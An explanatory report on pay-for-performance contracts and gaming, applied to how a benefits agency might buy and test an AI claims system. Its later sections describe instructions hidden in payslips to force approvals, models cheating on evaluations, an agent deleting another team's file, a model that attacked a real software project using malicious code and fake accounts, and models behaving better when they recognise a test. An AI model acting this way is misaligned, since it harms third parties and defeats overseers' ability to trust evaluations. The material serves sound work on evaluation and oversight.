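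Ho and colleagues also studied what happens when payment stops. The UK dropped many indicators in 2014, and Scotland ended the payments in 2016. For the 31 indicators with usable data, recorded quality fell a median of 10.7 points below its expected level within a year and 12.8 points below within three. These estimates are more reliable than those for the gains, because recorded quality had been steady before the payments stopped. For the 14 groups of indicators where the researchers could compare the start and end of payment directly, the median gain three years after payment began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9.

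Some of these changes were only in what doctors recorded. Five of the six largest first-year gains that Doran and colleagues found came from recording whether patients smoked, which doctors may already have been asking about. There was also some gaming. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were at the target, and were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year.

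The scheme also set payments badly. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012), in *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*, compared the payment for each indicator with the lives and healthy years that meeting the indicator could be expected to save, and found no relationship. A practice that maximized its payments would therefore not necessarily have done the most good.

Replacing a reward may do less damage than removing it. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, 29 of 36 practices accepted an offer to swap the national scheme for a local one that promoted more holistic care, with no financial penalty. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found only a small drop in performance on the old indicators. But these practices had volunteered, and the data cover only about a year on either side of the change.

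### When buyers can see only some of the quality

A published score can act like a bonus if customers use it to choose. The US government began publishing some quality measures for nursing homes in 2002, under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu 2012) compared how homes performed before and after the change, on both published and unpublished measures. Scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they had probably shifted attention toward the care that the published measures covered, as the seller with a fixed number of hours does in the multitask model.

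Customers responded to the scores, which supports this explanation. But publishing them seems to have improved quality mainly where homes faced strong competition, so the overall effect was probably modest.

Choosing a nonprofit seller may not prevent gaming. Lu found in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* that nonprofit nursing homes responded to disclosure as strongly as commercial ones, with the same decline in the kinds of care that the government disclosed less about. Nonprofit homes received fewer citations from inspectors, so they may have provided better care overall while still shifting effort towards the published scores.

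In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered bonuses for quantity in Chinese factories and collected more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. The workers produced more, but the quality of their work, which the bonuses didn't reward, fell. Because the researchers controlled the bonuses, an industry-wide trend is unlikely to explain the result, though factory work is very different from AI safety.

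### How job-training centres learned the rules

The clearest record of gaming comes from a US programme that trained poor people for work. From 1982, the Job Training Partnership Act gave more than 620 local centres wide discretion and offered them larger budgets for good results. An important measure of those results was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case.

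The centres had some choice over when trainees' employment was measured. Courty and Marschke (2003) recount in *Making Government Accountable* that centres in an earlier programme had kept some people enrolled for two or three years after last contact. The Labor Department therefore required centres to close each case within 90 days of the last training. Centres then closed the cases of employed trainees at once, before they could lose their jobs, and waited up to 90 days for the others to find work. Without this choice of dates, the measured employment rate would have been about 20% lower.

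That might be harmless, since a centre could have good reasons to keep helping someone who had no job. Delaying closures at the end of the year is harder to excuse. Suppose a centre needs a 64% employment rate to earn its award. It has closed 100 cases, 65 of them with jobs, and has ten open cases of people who are unemployed. If it closes those ten now, its rate drops to 59% and it loses the award, so it waits until next year. A centre with 75 successes would still have 68% after closing them, so it can close them now. So can a centre with 50, which has already missed the target. Courty and Marschke found that centres far above or far below the standard closed such cases sooner than those just above it.

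The gaming probably harmed the training as well as the honesty of the records. The centres that gamed the most produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee, and the same two economists conclude in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that gaming harmed the programme's real goal. They argue that keeping track of dates took staff away from training. But a badly run centre might both game more and train worse, so comparing centres can't show how much of the loss the gaming caused.

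In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke later surveyed administrators, and nine of the eleven who answered these questions said that staff had begun to follow trainees until that date. Some centres paid for childcare or transport, or pressed employers to keep trainees on. All of them stopped contacting trainees after the third month. Some of this help was probably useful, but the new rule may mainly have extended the centres' attention to trainees by three months.

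Even an honest count of jobs would have been a poor measure, because it includes people who would have found work anyway. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, could check this because 16 centres had randomly assigned applicants to the programme or to a control group that could not join it for 18 months. They divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and work history, and estimated how much the programme had helped each group. The short-run measures did not predict the longer-run benefits, and in some cases were higher for groups that benefited less.

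Adjusting each centre's score for the kind of people it serves did not fix this problem in Job Corps, another US training programme. *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?* (Schochet, 2014) found that adjustment changed the scores, but they still did not correlate with the programme's measured effects. A buyer who adjusts an AI vendor's accuracy for the difficulty of its claims could have the same problem if the records leave out what makes a claim difficult.

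Stronger incentives do not necessarily make gaming more damaging. Koning and Heinrich (2013) compared Dutch welfare-to-work contracts as they moved from partial to full payment by results. Providers picked easier clients and gamed the terms in other ways, but this had little effect on outcomes. With the stronger incentive, providers seem to have found jobs for more of the most employable clients, but not jobs that lasted longer.

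### The dispute over hospital readmissions

Since October 2012, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has cut payments to hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The penalty first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia and can now reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues reported in 2016 that readmissions for those conditions had fallen from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Readmissions for other conditions fell too, from 15.3% to 13.1%, so the penalty can explain only part of the change.

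Later research found that the fall was partly due to changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. Medicare adjusts for how sick patients are, so a hospital can improve its score by recording more diagnoses. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) attributed 63% of the fall in adjusted readmissions for the penalised conditions to this increased recording. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) found a cause other than gaming. Around 2011, new standards for electronic claims let hospitals list more diagnoses, and correcting for this roughly halved the apparent improvement.

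A more serious charge is that hospitals turned away patients who needed readmission. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about eight million Medicare hospital stays. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose beyond their earlier trend, by about 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.4 points for pneumonia, but not for heart attacks. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted.

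Rohan Khera and colleagues replied in the same year with another analysis of Medicare patients. They found that deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising before the programme, and that the trend did not change when the government announced it or began the penalties. Wadhera's own study found no increase in deaths within 45 days of admission. Deaths in hospital were falling over this period, so some very ill patients who would once have died there may have lived long enough to go home.

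The programme probably prevented some readmissions, though fewer than its supporters first thought, and whether it caused deaths is unsettled. Deaths at home don't count as readmissions, so a hospital can score better when a patient dies at home than when it readmits them. A penalty that counted both deaths and readmissions would remove that reward.

### Conditions that separate the successes from the failures

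Performance-based pay seems to work when the paid outcome is close to what the buyer values, the seller can't easily manipulate it, it occurs often enough to measure, and the unmeasured work contributes to it. The engine contracts met all four conditions fairly well. The other schemes had plenty of events to measure but fell short on at least one of the other three conditions.

How close a measure is to the buyer's goal depends partly on timing. An airline benefits from flying hours as they happen, but a government learns little about a trainee's later career from whether they have a job on a particular day. Better measures can also be slow and expensive. The randomised evaluation of the training programme took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. A buyer who wants quick and frequent results will often have to accept measures that are further from the goal.

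Sellers manipulate a count by choosing what goes into it as well as by falsifying it. The training centres chose the date, and British practices could exclude patients they judged unsuitable for a target. On average, the practices excluded 13% of patients for treatment targets and 3% for measurement targets. Many of those exclusions were surely right. But if a claims vendor could pass difficult cases to human reviewers and leave them out of its accuracy score, its score would rise without the system improving.

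The number of events a contract can measure depends on its size. The average engine in the Rolls-Royce sample came off its aircraft only 1.4 times in five years, but the whole sample had 1,076 removals. If removals happen independently, chance alone makes a count that large vary by about 3%. The typical time-and-materials customer had just two engines, so it would see about three removals in five years. Chance would make that count vary by around 60%, so the customer could not tell a 25% improvement from luck. *Contracting for Infrequent Restoration and Recovery of Mission-Critical Systems* points out that rare breakdowns also leave the supplier paying for people and equipment that sit idle most of the time.

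The link to unmeasured work matters most for safety, and a buyer can test part of it. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, propose checking whether a measure tracks the buyer's real goal less closely once it carries rewards. The benefits agency could record a candidate measure for six months without paying for it and compare it with careful reviews of a sample of cases. It could then attach a fee to the measure and repeat the comparison. If the score rose while its agreement with the reviews weakened, the vendor would probably be gaming the score. The test works only if the reviews can detect the unsafe behaviour.

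For the claims contract, the share of the system's refusals that an independent tribunal overturns is a more promising measure than the number of closed claims. Wrongful refusals matter to the agency, the vendor doesn't control the tribunal, and a large agency would have many appeals to count. Reading documents better would also reduce wrongful refusals and some kinds of manipulation. But nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received, so a vendor paid on this measure alone could improve its score by approving doubtful claims, including those with instructions hidden in the payslips.

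## How can a buyer test an AI system without teaching the seller to pass the test?

The benefits agency could test the claims system directly instead of waiting for tribunals to overturn its decisions. It could submit 200 invented applications, half of them with payslips containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim, and tie part of the vendor's fee to how many of these instructions the system ignores. This score would measure resistance to manipulation, which counts of closed claims and appeals do not, but the vendor could game it too.

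### How a score can rise while safety stays the same

If the vendor has seen the test, its engineers can train the system on those applications, and the system may pass but still obey the next instruction a claimant invents. The usual protection is a held-out test, whose content the vendor has not seen. (A later section covers the US federal rule on held-out data.) But the vendor usually runs the system on its own computers, so it receives the test applications the first time the agency submits them. The agency therefore needs new cases for each round, or at least a clause that forbids the vendor from keeping or studying the old ones.

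An AI system can also find the answers without the seller's help. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when a system solves a test task with information that the testers did not mean to give it. The security company Dreadnode audited 1,518 attempts by 22 leading models at 23 cybersecurity tasks (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so a buyer who relied on the pass rate would have overestimated them by more than half. Stern warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

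Asking a system after a test whether it cheated is a poor check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating tried it at least some of the time. When the institute asked the models about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

A vendor can also choose which results to show. Suppose the claims system resists 90% of hidden instructions, and a test uses 100 of them. If the vendor runs ten such tests and reports only the best result, it will report about 94% on average without having improved the system. A buyer can prevent this by running the test itself, or by requiring the vendor to register each test beforehand and report every result.

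Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, guards against both problems. In December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests for which it keeps the test items private and publishes every result. One of the 17 tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table adds some figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

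| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Scores for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can infer little about a model's score from who developed it. A contract that relies on such a score should name the exact model and require a retest whenever the vendor changes it.

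### Systems that recognise a test

A model can still notice that it is being tested despite private questions and full publication. This problem has become harder to ignore since July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside its assigned task during a cybersecurity test at AISI and attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

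In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a one-off by building 100 similar simulated scenarios and running eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
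| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 may overstate the effect of safety training. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on the explanation.

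The two zeros in the table also mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. A fee based only on the attack rate would treat the two models alike.

Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fake. It may attack only targets it judges to be fake, in which case 32% overstates how often it would attack real ones. Even so, the attacks broke the task's rules.

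Järviniemi and colleagues also compared what models said with what they did. They replayed the original incident, adding more and more information that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it attacked in every run when allowed to continue the task, even with 16 pieces of this information. Five other models often showed the same gap between their answers and their actions. A buyer who questions a system about its principles, in an interview or a safety questionnaire, may therefore learn little about how it behaves in the middle of a long task.

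A small experiment suggests that an AI system can behave much better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. If the result holds up, a buyer who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would have seen only about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the announcement.

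Different tests can also give different results for the same models. On a wider set of tasks, peralice found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, whereas Gray Swan had put both at 4.1%. A buyer who agreed to pay a fee for rates under 5% would owe it for both models under Gray Swan's test but for neither under peralice's.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers judged that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

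A vendor may teach a model to recognize tests without intending to. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about the test situation as it trained them to be more capable, and it reports that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds it hard to tell from outside whether a company's training has taught its models to game the benchmarks it reports. Vendors have a commercial reason to care because, as The Information notes, test recognition could undermine the scores they show to potential customers.

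The agency can at least measure the effect in its own system by presenting the same cases in two forms, one that is plainly a test and one that resembles ordinary work. It could then base the fee on the results from the second form. A large gap between the two sets of results would be a reason to doubt every other score the vendor has supplied.

### When should the buyer keep the test secret?

Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares an exam with a speed trap. Drivers slow down only near the police if they know where the police are. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers have to weigh the gain from speeding against the chance of a fine. Secrecy makes them obey the limit everywhere if there are enough police or the fine is high enough. Otherwise they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce their positions and at least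 protect those roads.

In the claims contract, suppose there are 100 kinds of attack and the agency can afford to test ten. Each failed test costs the vendor $100,000, so the whole $1 million fee is at stake. If the agency chooses the ten secretly and at random, leaving one kind undefended costs the vendor $10,000 on average. A vendor that can build each defence for $8,000 will build all 100. At $12,000 each it will build none, because each defence costs more than the average penalty it avoids. If the agency had announced the ten in advance, this vendor would have built defences against only those ten.

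The agency can do better than either extreme by publishing a list of the 80 worst kinds of attack and drawing the ten from that list. Leaving one undefended then carries an expected penalty of $12,500, so even the vendor with the higher costs defends all 80. Raising the penalty would also work if the vendor could pay it. Whatever numbers the agency chooses, secrecy protects only against attacks that the agency knows how to test, so a vendor faces no expected penalty for leaving out defenses against a kind of attack that no tester has thought of.

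The agency can also hide how much each property counts. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) studies a seller that knows which of two tasks is easier for it, while the buyer doesn't. The seller puts more effort into the easier task if it knows the weights, but if a coin toss will decide which task counts more, a seller that dislikes risk works on both as a hedge.

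Suppose the vendor has one team to divide between resistance to manipulation and honest summaries. It would cost the vendor $100,000 more to have the whole team work on summaries. The agency pays $1 million times the share of the team's effort that went into whichever property wins a coin toss. (Assume for now that it can measure this effort exactly.) If the vendor puts a share *x* into resisting manipulation, its expected pay is $500,000 whatever it does, and the variance is (2*x* − 1)²/4 in squared millions. With risk aversion *r*, the best choice is

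2*x* − 1 = 0.2/*r*

At *r* = 1, the vendor splits its team 60–40. At *r* = 0.2 or below, it assigns the whole team to resistance to manipulation, as it would if it knew that each property counted for half.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that opacity works best when the seller is very risk-averse and only slightly prefers one task to the other. The buyer must also strongly need both tasks done. The need for a risk-averse seller is a serious limitation for AI contracts, because a company with billions in revenue will hardly worry about a coin toss for $1 million.

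Opacity also adds risk to the vendor's fee, and the vendor will charge for it. Scores contain measurement error, and paying on one score instead of the average of two doubles the variance that independent errors add to the fee. The extra risk is smaller if the errors are small or tend to push both scores the same way.

The agency could instead choose the weights after seeing both scores, a scheme the three economists also analyse. If it wants to save money, it will put the weight on the lower score. The vendor then gains most by improving whichever property is weaker, even if it doesn't mind risk. The agency could get much the same effect without secrecy through a contract that ties the fee to the lower score.

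### Tests that look like ordinary work

An AI system may still recognize a test that the buyer has kept secret from the vendor. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), Eric Olav Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen ask what a buyer could achieve if the system could not tell a test from real use and did not remember earlier tests. Such tests might expose a misaligned system before the buyer relied on it. They would also give such a system a reason to behave well in real use, in case it was being tested.

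A simplified version shows why repeated tests are powerful. The agency runs *n* tests, rejects the system if it misbehaves in any of them, and then gives it one real task. A system that can't tell the difference must misbehave with the same probability *p* every time, so the chance that it passes all the tests and then misbehaves on the real task is

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an AI system can't tell the tests from the real task and misbehaves on each with independent probability *p*, and the buyer rejects it if it misbehaves in any test. A high *p* gets the system rejected, and a low *p* makes misbehaviour on the real task unlikely. The chance that the system passes every test and then misbehaves on the real task is at most 3.9% with nine tests or 0.37% with 99, whatever *p* is.

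Testing can still work when the system has some information about which tasks are real. Suppose a feature typical of real work appears in 90% of real tasks and 10% of tests. The limit with 99 tests rises ninefold, to 3.3%, and the agency needs about 900 tests to bring it back to 0.37%. But if real tasks have a recognisable feature that never appears in a test, running more tests doesn't lower the limit. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen likewise find that testing can still screen out misaligned systems that have partial information about whether a task is real. The agency can therefore gain far more from making tests more realistic than from running more of them.

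The benefits agency is well placed to make tests realistic because it controls the flow of claims. It can copy past applications, change the names, alter one document and submit the result through the usual channel, with a safeguard to prevent payment. AI developers often have to invent companies and websites for their tests, and GPT-6 Astra's reaction at AISI suggests that these are hard to make convincing.

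The agency can keep planting test cases after the launch. If one claim in 100 is a test and the system can't tell which, it will on average mishandle 99 real claims for each test it fails. If one in ten is a test, it will mishandle nine. This assumes that the agency notices every failed test, which is realistic for a wrongly approved payment but less so for a slightly slanted summary.

### When is a closer inspection worth its price?

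Careful checks cost money, so it makes sense to start with a cheap one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a vendor that secretly chooses which of several models to run, where better models cost more. The buyer sees a rough signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can either pay based on that signal or buy a closer inspection first. The contract lists the payment for every signal and every inspection result. The buyer looks for the contract that leaves it the most money after paying for the work and the inspections.

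In the paper's simplest example, good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the vendor 1, while bad work is worth nothing and costs nothing. The rough signal is useless, but a closer inspection costs 1 and always shows whether the work is good. To get good work, the buyer must inspect and then pay the vendor 1. The buyer therefore spends 2 to get something worth 2, so the cost of inspection cancels the whole gain from the deal.

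Random inspection seems to solve this in theory. If the buyer inspects one task in ten and pays 10 whenever it finds good work, the vendor still expects 1 per task. Inspections cost an average of 0.1 per task, so the buyer keeps 0.9. With one inspection in 100 and a payment of 100, it keeps 0.99. Saig and colleagues warn that this works "unrealistically well", since the average cost of inspection approaches zero as the payments grow without limit. A real buyer would run out of money, and a vendor with any dislike of risk would refuse to work for a tiny chance of a huge payment.

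They offer two more realistic versions. In one, the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate. This restriction is sensible because a buyer that owes 100 only after a good inspection would prefer never to inspect. In the other, an inspection can only reduce the payment, as when a reviewer finds a fault in work that had seemed fine. Random inspection then never costs more than the best fixed rule and sometimes costs less, though the researchers don't know how much less.

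In the simple example, either restriction eliminates the saving. Suppose inspections can only reduce pay and the buyer inspects half the tasks. A careless vendor saves 1 and gets caught half the time, so getting caught must cost it 2. The buyer has to offer 2 for every task, including the ones it doesn't inspect, and spends 2.5 per task to get work worth 2. With separate penalties in the contract, the buyer could pay less. If a cheaper model saves the vendor $2 per claim and the agency inspects one claim in 100, a penalty of a little over $200 each time it catches the vendor using that model would be enough.

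Saig and colleagues also calculated the best contracts from two existing sets of test results. The first covered three OpenAI models that answered the same 805 prompts. The rough signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer. They assumed a better answer was worth $2. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspected every short answer and paid $0.47 if it beat the reference. The buyer kept $1.00 per task, 14% more than under the best contract in which inspections did not depend on the signal.

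The second set covered six models and 500 software bugs. The buyer began with two quick tests and could pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the buyer did best by running them after the work passed both quick tests. At a higher price, the buyer did best by running them only after the work failed both, and at a still higher price, by not running them at all.

These calculations use old data, in which no vendor responded to the new terms. Vendors in the model can choose only which AI model to run, but a real vendor paid more for short answers could instruct the same AI model to write less. That would game the rough signal, and the 14% figure might no longer hold. Safety is another reason to inspect some of the work that looks successful, since a claim the system approved because of a hidden instruction will look much like any other approved claim.

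### Who should pay the tester?

So far we have assumed that the tester has no reason to favour the vendor, but the vendor often chooses and pays the tester. The Indian state of Gujarat, for example, requires polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor who reports too many violations may not get hired again.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The first group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the second, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams did back-checks, repeating a random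 sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

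Average emissions in the second group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the first, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. This is rare evidence that honest measurement changed pollution itself as well as the reported numbers. But the experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much the central pool, random assignment and back-checks each contributed. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could punish serious violations.

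### What carries over to AI evaluators

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain about the independence of these evaluators and the state of their science.

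Independent funding addresses part of the problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If the donors have no stake in AI developers, an evaluator with that much money doesn't need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's permission. In its work on cheating, AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. A developer that decides who gets early or deep access can reward a friendly evaluator without paying it, much as a Gujarat plant could reward a friendly auditor with next year's contract. An agency could reduce this power by writing a purchase contract that requires the vendor to give the same access to whichever tester the agency appoints.

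Assigning testers at random is harder for AI than for smokestacks because many firms can measure airborne particles, while few can judge whether a leading AI model is hiding something. Those few may already work with the vendor. Several agencies that buy the same system could keep a shared list of qualified testers and draw one at random. If ten agencies split a $500,000 test, each would pay $50,000, or 0.5% of the claims contract's yearly price.

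Back-checks would work only partly for AI systems. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with a better instrument and learn roughly what was coming out. A second team of AI testers could catch carelessness or dishonesty by repeating a sample of the first team's work. But if the system recognises both teams' tests, both will report the same reassuring result, and a tester whose pay depends on agreeing with the other team will lose money by finding a failure that team missed. A bonus for failures that the agency can reproduce would be safer, because a reproduced failure is evidence whatever the other team reported.

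The buyer may not be a neutral funder of tests either. Once the agency has announced its new claims system, a bad test result will embarrass the managers who chose it. Staff on weapons programmes had a similar conflict of interest, because they depended on the contractors whose award fees they recommended. An office that did not buy the system should therefore fund the testing and choose the tester.

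## How can payment cover failures that are rare or appear late?

The benefits agency's claims system may pass every test and run for a year without a known disaster. A careless vendor's system could easily do the same, as the earlier example of a clean-year bonus showed.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The agency's earlier test had 100 payslips with hidden instructions, so a system that resisted all of them might still obey 3% of such instructions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if the system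 fails once.

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of rare failures long ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

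AI systems are easier to test in one respect, because a vendor can run thousands of copies at once. But somebody has to decide whether each output was right, a burden that Butler and Finelli also mention. A computer can spot a wrongly approved payment, but if a reviewer needs 15 minutes to compare a case summary with its file, checking 30,000 summaries takes 7,500 hours, or more than four years' work for one person. For a disaster that the agency counts by the year, such as a large fraud, it would take 600 years without one to show that the yearly chance is below 0.5%.

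Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what a shorter record is worth. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the software, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* after a clean period *t*₀ is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After one clean year, an observer who knows nothing else about the vendor should put the chance of a second clean year at 50%, and of four more at only 20%. An agency usually knows something about its vendor and can be more optimistic, but most of that optimism then comes from what it believed beforehand. In one example, a tester who has seen software run for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours only if the tester more or less believed that from the start.

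A vendor's good track record adds only limited assurance. If ten out of ten earlier products met their safety targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance, or 92%. Statistical testing has a similar limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends such testing for the most critical systems, yet acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

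### Why 30,000 trials may be worth only 60

The 3/*n* formula assumes that trials are independent and typical of later use, but trials of an AI system rarely meet either condition. If the agency generates its 30,000 payslips from 60 templates, and the system reacts identically to every payslip from the same template, the agency has only 60 trials, and the upper bound is 5% instead of 0.01%. Pooling records with other agencies has the same weakness if they all use the same model, since a flaw in the model would affect all of them.

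Littlewood and Strigini warn that tests predict reliability only when the test cases statistically resemble real use, and that the same software can be far more reliable for one customer than for another. Real use of a claims system includes people who choose their inputs to make it fail. Even if only 1 in 10,000 attacks works, someone making 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then repeat whatever worked. If the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests will not make them representative of real use.

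A clean test record also counts for less after an update, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. Restarting the count after each change is the cautious choice, but a vendor that retrains its model every few months would then need 30,000 new clean trials each time. Repeated repair also brings smaller and smaller improvements, because the remaining faults cause failures so rarely. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

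The agency might buy a second system to check the first. If each misses 1 attack in 100 and they fail independently, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But in experiments with separately written programs, the gains were much smaller than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. If the second system misses half the attacks the first one misses, 1 attack in 200 gets through.

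### The fund manager who looks skilled

Paying for clean years can attract sellers who merely hide the risk of a disaster. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, illustrate this with an invented fund manager called Oz, who has no investment skill and raises $100 million. Oz sells options for $100,000 each. Each option pays $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens by the end of the year. Oz puts all the money into government bonds at 4%, enough to cover 111 options.

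There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. Otherwise, Oz has to hand nearly everything to the option holders. Before fees, investors can expect a return of about 4%, the same as from the bonds alone. But Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%. Over five years, Oz expects to collect more than $19 million, and there is a 59% chance that the fund closes without a crash and nobody finds out.

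Foster and Young prove that the trick is general. A manager with no skill can produce a record of multiplying the market's return by *x*₁ in the first year, *x*₂ in the second and so on with probability 1/(*x*₁*x*₂…). For a record of beating the market by 10% a year for five years, this is 1/1.1⁵, or 62%. Under any fee that never turns into a penalty, the unskilled manager expects to take at least as large a share of the fund's expected value as a skilled one with the same record. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* likewise finds that strategies with very rare, large losses are well suited to disguising luck as skill. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, argue that performance bonuses are a poor way to align managers' interests with shareholders'.

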